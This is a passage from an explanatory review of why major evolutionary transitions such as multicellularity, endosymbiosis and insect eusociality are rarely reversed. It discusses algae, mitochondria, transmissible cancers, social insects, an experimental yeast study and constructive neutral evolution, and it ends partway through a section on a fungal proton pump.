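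The history of *regA* is further evidence that the lineage kept its ability to reproduce as cells became sterile. Nedelcu and Michod searched the *Chlamydomonas* genome for related genes and predicted that the closest match would be active when photosynthesis was of no use. They kept cultures in the dark for three days, and the gene switched on while a gene for a light-harvesting protein became less active. Grochau-Wright and colleagues describe later experiments in which mutants without this gene, now called *RLS1*, kept multiplying when phosphate was scarce. The mutants outnumbered normal cells for a time, but then their viability fell. The gene therefore helps a solitary cell survive poor conditions by postponing reproduction.

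Grochau-Wright and colleagues think that an ancestor of *Volvox* duplicated a gene of this kind, and that one copy came to respond to a cell's size, which depends on its position in the colony, as well as to stress. A temporary pause in reproduction became permanent in some cells. The change added a gene and a new way of switching it on without removing anything that reproduction requires.

The gene's old role may also help to protect the division of labour. Cameron-Pack, König and colleagues (2022), in *A personal cost of cheating can stabilize reproductive altruism*, studied mutant body cells that regain reproduction. *The environmental cost of cheating to overcome cooperation in simple multicellular organisms* (2022) reports that about half of the normal reproductive cells died under stress, compared with all of the mutant ones. A body cell that starts to reproduce would therefore harm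 itself as well as its colony. The experiment tested cheating within a group, though, not whether *Volvox* could return to solitary life.

Other volvocine algae evolved a similar division of labour by different genetic routes. *Genome sequencing of the multicellular alga Astrephomene provides insights into convergent evolution* found no *regA*-like gene in *Astrephomene*, which also has sterile body cells. *Eudorina elegans* normally has no sterile cells, but *Plasticity and the evolution of group-level regulation of cellular differentiation* reports that cold shock makes it produce small swimming cells that never reproduce. Its ancestors probably never had permanent body cells, so these colonies may resemble an early stage in which a lineage can make sterile cells without depending on them. A cell in such algae can become wholly dependent on its colony even though its lineage loses very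 little.

### Genes that moved from mitochondria to the nucleus

Mitochondrial genomes have shrunk. *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer* reports that mitochondria and chloroplasts have fewer than 5 per cent as many genes as their free-living bacterial relatives. Many of the missing genes are gone entirely. Others are now in the nucleus, and the cell makes their proteins outside the organelle and imports them. *Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity* reports that mitochondria contain about 1,400 different proteins. Human mitochondrial DNA encodes only 13 of them.

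It may seem odd that an organelle could lose an essential gene and survive. The explanation lies in the order of events, which *A Census of Nuclear Cyanobacterial Recruits in the Plant Kingdom* divides into three stages:

1. A piece of the organelle's DNA enters the nuclear genome, while the original gene continues to work.
2. The nuclear copy begins to function. If the organelle still needs the protein, the cell must have a way to deliver it there.
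3. The original gene decays or disappears, since the nuclear copy now does its job.

Until the organelle loses its own copy of a transferred gene, the cell could reverse the transfer by losing the nuclear copy. Afterwards, the organelle needs the nucleus to hold the gene, the rest of the cell to make the protein, and an import system to bring the protein in. Each completed transfer adds another function the organelle would have to regain to live independently.

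Several advantages may favour moving genes from organelles to the nucleus. *Cellular and environmental dynamics influence species-specific extents of organelle gene retention* lists protection from chemical damage and copying errors inside the organelle, as well as escape from Muller's ratchet, because genes in the nucleus can recombine through sex. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* adds models in which gene loss or transfer saves the cell energy. Genes are still moving to the nucleus in several species, and experiments have measured the rate in plants.

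No known lineage of oxygen-using eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei) has lost all its mitochondrial DNA, though all of it should eventually disappear if the models are complete. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* dismisses the only reported exception as a probable artefact. One proposed reason that mitochondria keep some genes is that the proteins they encode are too water-repellent to import easily. *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane* argues instead that chloroplasts and mitochondria need certain genes nearby to keep the flow of electrons in balance. On either account, the remaining genes are kept because they help the organelle work inside the cell. The 13 proteins that human mitochondria still encode are all parts of the respiratory machinery and would not enable a mitochondrion to live alone.

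To return to life as a bacterium, a mitochondrion would have to regain hundreds of genes. Regaining ten or even a hundred would not let it survive outside the cell, so selection for independent life could not favour the intermediate steps. Mitochondria are the clearest support for the claim that parts stay because they have lost what they would need to live independently. The barrier is one-sided, however. The nucleus has gained genes from the partnership, and as West and colleagues acknowledged, a few host lineages have lost their mitochondria.

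### Why losing a useful function can pay

A free-living microbe can also lose genes because its neighbours perform the same function. In 2012 Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed the Black Queen hypothesis, named after the queen of spades, which players of Hearts usually try to avoid. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* describes the conditions. Some microbes, called helpers, use resources to perform a function whose benefits leak out to the whole community. Others, called beneficiaries, use the benefits and save resources by losing the genes for that function. As helpers become rare, the benefit becomes scarce and losing the genes is no longer an advantage, so some helpers remain.

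Let c be the reduction in fitness from performing the function, and s(h) the reduction from lacking it when a share h of the community are helpers. A helper has a fitness of 1 − c and a beneficiary 1 − s(h), so losing the function is advantageous as long as s(h) is less than c. Suppose, for illustration, that performing the function reduces fitness by 2 per cent, that lacking it in a community with no helpers reduces fitness by 20 per cent, and that this harm declines steadily to zero as helpers increase to a tenth of the community. Beneficiaries then have the advantage until only 9 per cent of cells are helpers. Most of the community can come to depend on a small minority, although each loss was advantageous when it occurred.

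The standard example is *Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium extremely abundant in the open ocean. It lacks catalase, an enzyme that breaks down toxic hydrogen peroxide. *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes* found that it relies on other microbes to remove the peroxide from surface water. The earliest-branching type of *Prochlorococcus* also lacks catalase but tolerates more peroxide than its relatives, perhaps because it has other defences and a thicker cell wall. Tolerance fell in the later lineages as the genome shrank, which suggests that dependence deepened in stages.

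*Prochlorococcus* depends on a service that many species can provide. Morris and his colleagues assigned the role of helper to bacteria that feed on organic matter, and laboratory studies often use one called *Alteromonas*. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* found that photosynthetic competitors also protect *Prochlorococcus*. It suggests that they may have contributed to the loss of catalase, but notes that this can no longer be tested. *Prochlorococcus* cells still divide on their own rather than reproducing as part of a larger unit, so *Prochlorococcus* has lost a function it needs without undergoing a transition in individuality.

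When several functions are leaky, each species can lose a different one, and the species come to depend on each other. According to *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, such losses do not guarantee that the species will coexist stably. If a leaky function runs short, selection favours cells that still perform it, but this does not restore the genes that other lineages have deleted, and those lineages may decline. Bacteria can sometimes acquire genes from other species, so a deletion is less final for them than it would be for most animals.

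The Black Queen hypothesis explains why the early steps towards dependence can be advantageous, but not why partners come to reproduce as one unit, as a host cell and its mitochondria do.

### Cells that escaped a body

If animal cells stay in the body because they lack something they need to live outside it, then cells that have escaped should still be getting it from somewhere. The best-known escape is HeLa, the first human cell line able to divide indefinitely in the laboratory, which George Gey and colleagues established in 1951 from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer. *HeLa-CCL2 cell heterogeneity studied by single-cell DNA and RNA sequencing* reports more than 300 strains descended from it, one of which grows suspended in liquid. HeLa cells have abnormal numbers and arrangements of chromosomes, and vary widely from cell to cell.

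HeLa cells also compete well with other cell lines. *Rapid detection of low‐level HeLa cell contamination in cell culture* describes how they adapt to many culture liquids, multiply unusually fast and often displace the cell lines they contaminate. Cells descended from an animal body can clearly divide and even compete as single cells.

The laboratory supplies almost everything else HeLa cells need. *Low-molecular-weight metabolites from lactic acid bacteria suppress cervical cancer progression*, for example, describes growing them at 37 °C in humid air with 5 per cent carbon dioxide, in a nutrient solution containing antibiotics and 10 per cent fetal calf serum. A pond amoeba hunts its own food and pumps out the water that seeps into it. HeLa cells descend from cells that lived in body fluid of nearly constant composition, and they have no comparable way to feed or control their water content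 in a pond.

West and colleagues judge dependence relative to a particular group, since every organism relies on others for something. A lion depends on zebras for food, but not in the way its cells depend on one another. By this test, HeLa cells have left the group in a narrow sense, because they no longer need the other cells of Henrietta Lacks's body. They live and reproduce as separate cells, generation after generation, but only where people maintain a substitute for the body's internal conditions.

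Transmissible cancers have lasted without a laboratory. The canine transmissible venereal tumour began in one dog and spreads when living tumour cells move to another dog during mating. The lineage has outlived its founder by thousands of years. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* puts its age at about 11,000 years, and *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* puts it at 4,000 to 8,500.

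Each tumour is nevertheless temporary. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* reports that about 13 per cent of the cells survive experimental transmission and form a visible tumour, which grows for a time and then stops growing, shrinks, or stops and later shrinks. *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* reports that tumours usually regress after three to nine months. The lineage persists only if some cells reach another dog before then.

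The dog tumour has also taken mitochondrial DNA from its hosts at least five times, according to sequences from 449 tumours around the world. Selection has removed harmful mutations from the captured DNA, which is evidence that the tumour needs working mitochondria. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* suggests that because the tumour reproduces without sex, Muller's ratchet may damage its mitochondria until it needs replacements. Although the cells have left their original body, they may therefore still depend on dogs.

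Tasmanian devils carry two younger transmissible cancers. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* compared mutations in 119 tumours and dated the first, DFT1, to 1986 and the second, DFT2, to 2011. DFT1 spreads when devils bite one another. *Evolution and lineage dynamics of a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils* examined 648 DFT1 tumours and found that the lineage had split early into five branches, two of which died out. The paper describes the lineage as remarkably stable overall. DFT1 cells also grow in the laboratory, where separate cultures evolved in similar ways.

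| Escaped cells | What they can do | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| HeLa | Divide indefinitely outside a body and displace other cell lines | Warmth, prepared nutrients, serum and protection from microbes |
| Dog tumour | Outlive each host and spread worldwide | Living dogs, contact during mating and, at times, new mitochondrial DNA |
| Devil tumours | Outlive each host; DFT1 cells also grow in the laboratory | Living devils and close contact, or a laboratory |

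Each of these lineages now lives in an incubator or in a body other than the one in which it arose, and none has become a free-living microbe. This fits the claim that animal cells lack functions needed to live on their own, but division of labour may not have caused every loss. An animal's body also protects its cells, so a lineage could lose the ability to cope with fresh water or starvation simply because none of its cells had to face them.

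The absence of a free-living case is weaker evidence than it seems. Most tumour cells die with their host and never reach a habitat where partial independence would help them. HeLa cells have grown outside a body for decades, but laboratories keep them in rich medium, which selects for growth in that medium and not for the ability to feed themselves. These cases do not show how long a lineage would take to become independent if its environment favoured each small step.

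### The claim that cancer is a return to single-celled life

The atavism hypothesis treats cancer as a more literal reversion. *Is Cancer Metabolism an Atavism?* traces the idea to 1893 and credits its modern form to Paul Davies and Charles Lineweaver, and separately to Mark Vincent, in 2011. They propose that recently evolved controls fail in a tumour and older systems take over, helping the cell survive harsh, unstable conditions.

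*How the evolution of multicellularity set the stage for cancer* cites as evidence that cancer cells compete with their neighbours and often rely on fermentation, as many microbes do. It also notes that their genomes are unstable, and that some single-celled organisms raise their mutation rate under stress. A disproportionate number of the genes associated with cancer are ones that humans share with single-celled life. In *Comment on ‘How the evolution of multicellularity set the stage for cancer’*, Jézéquel and Campone (2018) welcome the model as a framework that unites many observations.

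These likenesses can be explained more simply. Genes that control cell division are ancient because every dividing cell needs them, so any cell that multiplies quickly, including a healthy embryonic cell, will use old genes heavily. To support the idea that tumours revive an ancient programme, researchers would need to show that tumours activate ancient genes in a coordinated way that rapid growth alone does not explain. The more common view, which relies on mutation alone, also explains why the newer controls fail.

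Cancer cells' behaviour under stress poses a more specific difficulty. When nutrients run out, single-celled algae switch on *RLS1* and stop reproducing, which keeps them alive. Grochau-Wright and colleagues think animals probably inherited this trade-off from single-celled ancestors, and they cite research in which cancer cells became more sensitive to nutrient shortage because they failed to put maintenance ahead of growth. If the trade-off was inherited, a cancer cell that fails to make it has lost part of its single-celled inheritance and, in this respect, resembles a *Volvox* regenerator more than a healthy *Chlamydomonas*.

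*The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* describes how cancer cells that have stopped cooperating with the body can cooperate with one another, and how cheats could then arise among them. A tumour may therefore be closer to a poorly organised group than to a population of independent cells.

Supporters disagree about where the supposed regression leads. *Mutation or not, what directly establishes a neoplastic state* argues that each cancer lineage is a new or partly new single-celled species, and cites the long survival of HeLa and the dog tumour. But both lineages depend on conditions that others provide, and their survival shows only that they can maintain themselves in those conditions. *Stepping From Modeling Cancer Plasticity to the Philosophy of Cancer* presents a version in which the tumour returns to the state of a loose cell colony that preceded stable animals. Such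 a colony could not reproduce itself, so on that version even a complete relapse would not produce a lineage able to live on its own.

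## Permanent commitment when the group is founded

Ratcheting and gene loss gradually change groups that already exist. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, argue that the barrier to reversal is a single change, which only groups founded in a certain way can reach. This change makes every member of the colony either a breeder or a helper for life, whereas previously an animal would help others breed when circumstances made that worthwhile and might still breed later. On this view, the lineage has then passed its point of no return, though later traits can make the colony larger or more efficient.

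Boomsma and Gawne's main cases are social insects. Biologists call a species eusocial if its colonies contain overlapping generations, its members raise young together, and some reproduce while others mostly help. This definition, which Edward O. Wilson popularised in the 1970s, covers very different societies. In *Polistes* paper wasp colonies, a dominant female suppresses the ovaries of the others, and if she disappears, another can take her place. Yellowjacket workers have different bodies from their queen and never mate. Boomsma and Gawne reserve the word "superorganism" for colonies with permanent castes, like those of yellowjackets, following William Morton Wheeler, who described ant colonies as organisms in 1911.

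By their count, four groups of insects made this transition: the ants, the vespine wasps (yellowjackets and hornets), the higher termites, and a group of corbiculate (pollen-basket) bees that includes honeybees, bumblebees and stingless bees. They describe the route in three steps. First, some individuals specialise in founding nests and breeding. Then some of the offspring take on roles that permanently lower their fertility, as soldiers do in the lower termites. Finally, all the remaining members become either mated breeders or unmated workers. At that point no individual is still totipotent (able to mate and raise offspring of both sexes), and selection can begin to adapt each caste to the permanent presence of the other.

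Boomsma and Gawne also make irreversibility part of their definition of a major transition, which again risks circularity. But their criterion for the point of no return avoids this, because biologists can check whether workers ever mate without knowing whether any lineage has returned to solitary life. The claim that permanent castes prevent reversal can therefore be tested.

### Hamilton's rule and lifetime monogamy

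The argument about founding uses William Hamilton's 1964 rule for when natural selection favours helping relatives. Suppose a young female can either leave to breed or stay and help her mother. If she stays, she gives up c offspring of her own, and b extra siblings survive because of her help. Her relatedness to her own offspring is r_o, and her average relatedness to her siblings is r_s. Selection favours staying if b × r_s is greater than c × r_o.

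If the mother mates with only one male in her life, a daughter's relatedness to her siblings and to her own offspring both average 0.5. The two terms cancel, and the condition becomes b > c. A daughter who could raise 10 offspring alone would pass on an average of 5 copies of any one of her genes. If her help adds 11 siblings, they carry an average of 5.5 copies, so she does slightly better by staying. If two males had fathered equal shares of the brood, her relatedness to siblings would average 0.375. Then 11 siblings would carry only about 4.1 copies, and she would do better to leave.

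| Males that fathered the brood | Average relatedness to siblings | Extra siblings needed to outweigh 10 offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 19 |

These figures are calculated from the rule and assume that the males share paternity equally. They apply to termites, and to bees, wasps and ants if the colony raises equal numbers of brothers and sisters.

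Under lifetime monogamy, then, even a small advantage from helping is enough for selection to favor it in every daughter and every generation. Where the mother's mating varies, some daughters gain by leaving, and selection preserves their ability to do so. Boomsma and Gawne conclude that strict monogamy was necessary for permanent castes to evolve but not sufficient, because the advantage also had to persist without a break for a huge number of generations while separate developmental pathways for queens and workers became established. Their account, like ratcheting, includes a long, gradual stage, but places it before the point of no return.

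Hamilton's rule alone does not prove that monogamy was necessary. If helping added 20 siblings for every 10 offspring given up, selection would favor staying to help even in a colony with ten fathers. Evolutionary trees provide stronger support. *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality* (Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues, 2008) compared how often females mate in 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants. Mating with a single male was ancestral in all eight independent eusocial lineages examined, and mating with several males always evolved later.

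Boomsma and Gawne place only three groups of bees, wasps and ants beyond the point of no return, so several of those eight lineages began with monogamy but never developed permanent castes. Honeybees did develop them, and their workers have not gone back to mating even though queens now mate with many males. Monogamy may explain how a lineage reached permanent castes, but something else must keep it there. Boomsma and Gawne attribute the permanence to the rewired development of queens and workers.

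### The parallel with a fertilised egg

Boomsma and Gawne see the same logic in the origin of animal bodies. A sperm and an egg fuse for life, much as a termite king and queen pair for life, and a body cell that never contributes to eggs or sperm corresponds to a worker that never mates. All the body's cells descend from the fertilised egg, so, apart from new mutations, a cell's relatedness is 1 to both its sister cells and its own daughters. Relatedness therefore cancels out of Hamilton's rule again.

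Slime mould cells that gather from different places likewise resemble wasps of the same generation that set up a nest together. Boomsma and Gawne argue that such gatherings have never produced permanent castes or complex bodies, because their members are more closely related to their own offspring than to one another's.

The parallel is weaker for plants. Most animals set aside reproductive cells early in development, while plants form them late, from tissue that also makes stems and leaves. Boomsma and Gawne acknowledge that plants, large algae and fungi form reproductive lines repeatedly during growth. Since West and colleagues count plants as having completed the transition, an early and final separation of germ and body cells cannot be the only reason multicellular life lasts.

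Boomsma and Gawne also disagree with West and colleagues, who exclude the stingless bee *Melipona* because of conflict within its colonies. Boomsma and Gawne include stingless bees because conflicts over who reproduces do not restore a worker's ability to mate. Honeybee workers, for example, kill their brothers but still depend on the colony. They argue that members of a colony or body can disagree about reproduction while cooperating fully in finding food, building and defence, and that cooperation in those tasks made the larger unit worth forming.

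### Sterile workers and unmated workers

Bernadou, Kramer and Korb (2021), in *Major Evolutionary Transitions in Social Insects, the Importance of Worker Sterility*, consider the transition complete at a later stage, only when a colony's workers have lost their reproductive organs or have ovaries that serve purposes other than reproduction. Such a worker can pass on genes only by helping relatives to breed, so its evolutionary interests lie entirely with the colony.

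The difference matters most in bees, wasps and ants, because their males develop from unfertilised eggs. A honeybee worker that never mates can therefore still produce sons. Boomsma and Gawne count honeybees as having crossed the point of no return, but Bernadou and colleagues do not. Among termites, Bernadou and colleagues accept only the family Termitidae. Among ants, they name *Pheidole*, *Monomorium* and *Cardiocondyla* as genera with fully sterile workers.

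They also object to loss of totipotency as a criterion. In many lower termites, workers can no longer become winged adults that leave to found new colonies, but they commonly breed inside the nest where they hatched. These workers have lost part of their reproductive ability but can still have offspring of their own. Some of these species also have workers with distinctive bodies, so body shape alone would misclassify them.

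Neither test, however, covers the individual most likely to reverse the transition. A honeybee worker that can produce only sons could not start a self-sustaining line by herself, whether or not biologists call her sterile. A return to solitary life would more plausibly begin with a queen whose first brood all became breeders. A honeybee queen cannot easily raise such a brood alone because she needs a swarm of workers to start a nest, but a bumblebee queen founds her nest alone in spring and raises the first workers herself. Permanent castes explain why workers cannot leave and breed, but they do not explain why no bumblebee lineage has lost its workers and returned to solitary life.

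Bernadou and colleagues tested whether sterility goes with evolutionary success, measured by number of species. Ant genera with sterile workers contained more species than those without. Termites showed a similar trend, but it disappeared once the analysis allowed for shared ancestry. A group can have many species because its lineages split often or rarely die out, so we can't infer from these counts how often lineages return to solitary life.

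### Losses of social life in bees

If permanent castes make eusociality hard to reverse, reversals should occur among insects that lack them. The best evidence comes from halictids, or sweat bees. Danforth (2001), in *Evolution of sociality in a primitively eusocial lineage of bees*, mapped social behaviour onto their family trees. He chose sweat bees because eusociality arose in them recently and more than once, whereas ants and termites became social so long ago that they have no close solitary relatives left to compare.

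Researchers using these trees have inferred three origins of eusociality, about 20 to 22 million years ago, and up to twelve losses, according to *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions* (Chenoweth, Tierney and colleagues, 2007). The exact numbers depend on the tree and the method. Danforth and colleagues presented a larger analysis at a scientific meeting, covering more than 200 species, that raised the possibility of a single origin. Fewer origins would generally mean more losses, because more of the solitary species would have social ancestors. But a method that underestimates how often eusociality arose will overestimate how often it was lost, much as the tests that Goldberg and Igić examined reported false regains.

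Differences within living species make the reversals easier to believe. *Limited social plasticity in the socially polymorphic sweat bee Lasioglossum calceatum* describes how solitary and eusocial populations of this bee differ. In both, a mated female digs a burrow in spring and raises a first brood. In eusocial populations, at least some daughters stay and help raise a second brood. In solitary ones, the daughters mate, hibernate and start their own nests the following year. Eusocial life is possible only where the season is long enough for two broods. A lineage that moved to a colder place could therefore return to solitary life without recovering any lost organ or gene, because its females had never lost the ability to breed.

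No comparable loss is firmly established in the groups with permanent castes. *Phylogeny and evolution of eusocial insects* reports that ants became eusocial once and never lost it. Orchid bees, which belong to the same corbiculate group as honeybees but live alone or share nests without a worker caste, may be an exception. Cardinal and Danforth (2011), in *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees*, inferred that the common ancestor of all corbiculate bees was already eusocial at least 87 million years ago and that orchid bees later lost eusociality. This loss would contradict Boomsma and Gawne if the ancestor had permanent castes like a bumblebee's, but would resemble the losses in sweat bees if the ancestor's daughters could still mate.

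More recent family trees may remove the exception. *Nest founding by mixed kin groups in communally nesting orchid bees* reports that researchers now think orchid bees branched off before the other three groups. Eusociality could then have evolved once, after that split, and never been lost.

Some species have also stopped producing workers. *Recombination, chromosome number and eusociality in the Hymenoptera* notes that most apparent losses of eusociality involve social parasites, which use the workers of other species. Some bumblebees live this way. Boomsma and Gawne treat such changes as reductions rather than reversals, since the parasite has not returned to the free-living state of its ancestors. This is reasonable, because the parasite still needs a colony, as the dog tumour still needs a dog. But these parasites show that a lineage can lose its own worker caste more easily than it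 can return to raising young without any workers at all.

### Old societies without permanent castes

Sweat bees differ from ants in age as well as in castes, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Chenoweth and colleagues separated the two factors by studying allodapine bees. Their colonies rarely contain more than ten females, and in nearly all species every female can nest and breed alone. If permanent castes were needed to prevent reversals, allodapines should have reverted repeatedly.

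The one apparent loss of social life among the allodapine bees was in an African species, *Halterapis nigrinervis*, which an earlier study of eleven nests had described as solitary. Chenoweth and colleagues collected 52 nests and found more than one adult female in 28 of them. Nests with one female contained an average of 0.75 young, compared with 2.13 in nests with two. Larger females also tended to have larger ovaries than their nestmates, a sign of a reproductive hierarchy. The species was therefore social, which left no known loss of social life among the allodapines, although they have been social for at least 40 million years.

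| Group | Do all workers remain unmated for life? | Approximate age of social life | Reported returns to solitary life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants, vespine wasps, higher termites | Yes | More than 65 million years | None |
| Honeybees, bumblebees, stingless bees | Yes | More than 65 million years | None |
| Paper wasps, lower termites | No | More than 65 million years | None |
| Allodapine bees | No, in nearly all species | More than 40 million years | None |
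| Halictid bees | No | 20 to 22 million years | Up to 12 |

The ages in the table are Chenoweth and colleagues' figures for each broader group, and the castes follow Boomsma and Gawne. Chenoweth and colleagues report no losses in any termites or social vespid wasps, including those without permanent castes, so the third row adds a difficulty that the allodapines alone might not.

Chenoweth and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the insects protect their young. A halictid mother seals each egg in its own cell with all the food it will need, so the young have some protection even if she dies. Allodapine young grow up together in an open tunnel, where an adult has to feed and guard them, so a mother living alone leaves them exposed whenever she forages. Ants, termites and social wasps also raise dependent young in unsealed chambers or cells. But in many ant subfamilies, a founding queen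 forages and raises her first brood without workers, so an inability to raise young alone cannot explain why those lineages stay social.

Some ants also challenge the idea of a strict point of no return. Chenoweth and colleagues describe several lineages that lost the queen caste, leaving species in which all females can reproduce. Boomsma and Gawne accept that some ants have lost castes but maintain that no lineage has returned to the ancestral state in which colony members keep the full ability to mate and breed. These descriptions are hard to reconcile without examining each species. The researchers agree, however, that none of these ants became solitary, which suggests that regaining the ability to reproduce does not by itself end group life.

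The evidence from nests is correlational, since females may stay in nests that were already doing well. To test the explanation, Chenoweth and colleagues propose looking at places where raising young alone has become easier, to see whether species there have returned to solitary life after evolving worker or soldier castes. Some thrips and aphids have already lost their soldiers, but in those groups not every member had committed to a caste for life. A solitary species descended from ants or yellowjackets would be much stronger evidence against Boomsma and Gawne's view.

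Living in groups for tens of millions of years does not reliably lead to permanent castes either. *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees with Only Two Origins* finds that true worker castes arose only twice in the larger group to which allodapines belong, even though social life in that group began in the age of the dinosaurs. It discusses the proposal that sterile workers evolved in two allodapine species because harsh conditions made it hard both to leave the nest and to survive long enough to inherit it. If so, permanent commitment depends on an unusual combination of circumstances.

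### Clonal and aggregative groups of cells

*Group formation, relatedness and the evolution of multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compared species that form clonal groups of cells with species whose groups can contain unrelated cells. The clonal species were more likely to be obligately multicellular, meaning they can reproduce only as a group. Boomsma and Gawne rely on this study for their argument about cells, and add that aggregations of unrelated cells have never evolved more than very simple differences between cell types.

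This association fits the idea that how a group forms limits how committed its members can become. But comparing living species cannot show when the limit acts. Aggregative lineages might never become obligately multicellular, or they might do so and then revert more often, and either history could leave the same pattern today.

Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023) set out other possible explanations in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*. Clonal groups have evolved more often in water and aggregative ones on land, so the difference in complexity may come from the habitat. Complex multicellular life arose in only five lineages, whose single-celled ancestors may already have had more useful abilities. All known natural transitions to multicellularity happened more than 200 million years ago, so no one can observe the process in living lineages.

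Pentz and colleagues therefore compared clonal snowflake yeast, made by deleting *ACE2*, with aggregative floc yeast engineered from the same ancestor. In the floc yeast, they put *FLO1*, a gene for a sticky surface protein, under the control of a switch that galactose turns on. Floc cells separate after dividing and then stick to any other floc cells they meet. The team grew twenty populations of each kind in liquid containing galactose. Every 24 hours for 24 weeks, or about 700 generations, they kept the cells that sank fastest and used them to start the next round of growth.

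Each round selected for fast growth and then for fast settling. The researchers competed one isolate from each evolved population against its ancestor and measured its advantage in each phase separately. Cells gain an advantage in the growth phase mainly by dividing faster, and in the settling phase mainly by belonging to larger or denser groups.

| Change after 24 weeks | Clonal snowflake yeast | Aggregative floc yeast |
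|---|---|---|
| Settling speed when grown alone | 1.3 times the ancestor's | 12 times the ancestor's |
| Overall fitness | 7 per cent higher | 15 per cent higher |
| Fitness during growth | 5.5 per cent higher | 24 per cent higher |
| Fitness during settling | 28 per cent higher | 3 per cent higher, not distinguishable from zero |
| Isolates with a detectable settling advantage | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

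The floc yeast evolved to settle twelve times as fast but gained almost nothing from it in competition, because its groups contained a mix of strains. Pentz and colleagues measured assortment, which is 1 if every group contains a single strain and 0 if strains mix at random. Snowflake yeast scored 1, while five evolved floc isolates averaged 0.06. When a stickier floc cell formed a large, fast-sinking group, its ancestor's cells in that group sank with it. In snowflake yeast, a mutation that improved a cluster helped only the cells that carried it.

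Clonal growth also had a disadvantage. A useful new mutation in floc yeast can spread into many groups, but in snowflake yeast it stays in a few clusters. Those clusters may all be lost by chance when the researchers discard the slow-settling part of the culture. Evolved snowflake isolates carried an average of three mutations, compared with five in floc isolates. Clonal groups are better at turning group-level benefits into evolutionary change, but they are more exposed to genetic drift.

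The experiment is good evidence that clonal development makes groups adapt more readily as groups, because the two kinds of yeast began with nearly identical genes and faced the same selection. It does not measure how easily either kind could return to single-celled life. The ancestors in the competitions also formed groups, and the settling phase always favoured groups, so the results do not show how a released cell would fare alone. Bourrat and colleagues pointed out that adapting to a group need not make a cell less fit on its own.

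The two yeasts also differ from the start in how easily their cells can become solitary. A floc population always includes some loose cells, and without galactose its cells would largely stop sticking together. The snowflake strain lacks the entire *ACE2* gene, so a small mutation cannot repair it, although a mutation elsewhere might free the cells. Counting how often single cells appeared would therefore partly measure how the researchers built the strains. A fairer test would separate cells from evolved and ancestral groups of both kinds, then compete them in conditions that favor solitary cells. If clonal growth makes reversal harder, evolution in groups should have reduced the performance of the separated snowflake cells more than that of the floc cells.

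## Entrenchment without any advantage

In every account so far, a benefit helps explain the dependence. Ratcheting mutations help cells living in groups, division of labour makes a pair of specialists more productive, and a daughter with a monogamous mother can gain by staying at home. Constructive neutral evolution requires no benefit, but its proponents argue that the dependence it produces can still be hard to undo. Most of the evidence comes from proteins.

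### How a spare partner becomes necessary

Arlin Stoltzfus set out the idea in 1999, and Michael Gray and colleagues developed it in 2010 under the name "irremediable complexity". *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* compares their terms. Stoltzfus uses "excess capacity" for an ability that a system has but does not need. Gray and colleagues use "pre-suppression" because the remedy for a defect is already in place when the defect arises.

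*Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* explains the process with two factors, A and B. Suppose both are proteins, and B happens to bind A without affecting what A does. A mutation then arises that would normally disable A, for instance by making it too unstable to hold its shape. Binding to B keeps A working, so the mutation does not harm the cell and selection does not remove it. If the mutation spreads through the population by chance, A can no longer work without B. The cell then needs two proteins for a job that one used to do, and has gained no new ability.

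Chance can do this even in large populations. In a population of N cells, a neutral mutation (one with no effect on fitness) has a 1 in N chance of eventually displacing the alternatives. If each cell acquires such mutations at a rate u per generation, N × u new ones arise in every generation. Neutral mutations therefore take over at a rate of N × u × 1/N = u, whatever the population's size.

Selection, however, efficiently removes a slightly harmful mutation once its disadvantage is much larger than 1/N. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* notes that organisms under weak selection are slow to lose parts that do nothing, which gives those parts time to acquire some activity. If that activity overlaps with an older part's, mutations weaken both until either one activity disappears or the organism depends on both parts.

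A return to independence is also possible here. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* describes the ratchet as a matter of probability. Restoring A's independence would require reversing the mutation that removed it, whereas many other mutations, in A or elsewhere in the genome, could create further dependence. Living systems also tend to tolerate an added component better than a missing one. A mutation in this kind of ratchet only has to be harmless to the cell within its group, while in type 1 ratcheting it has to help the cell there.

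### The fungal proton pump

The best-known experimental case is a molecular pump that moves protons across membranes to make compartments inside the cell acidic. The pump has a rotating ring of proteins, which in animals contains two kinds, Vma3 and Vma16. In fungi the ring contains a third, Vma11, and the pump fails if any of the three is missing. Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that duplicated at least 800 million years ago.

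In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012) asked how both copies became indispensable. They compared 139 related proteins from living species, inferred the most probable sequences of the ancestral proteins and synthesised the genes for them. They put these genes into baker's yeast that lacked one or more of its own ring proteins. Such yeast cannot grow on food with a lot of calcium chloride, so growth showed that the pump was working again.

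| Ancestral protein added | Yeast lacking Vma3 | Yeast lacking Vma11 | Yeast lacking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single protein from before the duplication | Grows | Grows | Grows partially |
| Early Vma3 | Grows | Does not grow | Does not fully recover |
| Early Vma11 | Does not grow | Grows | Does not fully recover |
| Early Vma3 and early Vma11 together | Not needed | Not needed | Grows |

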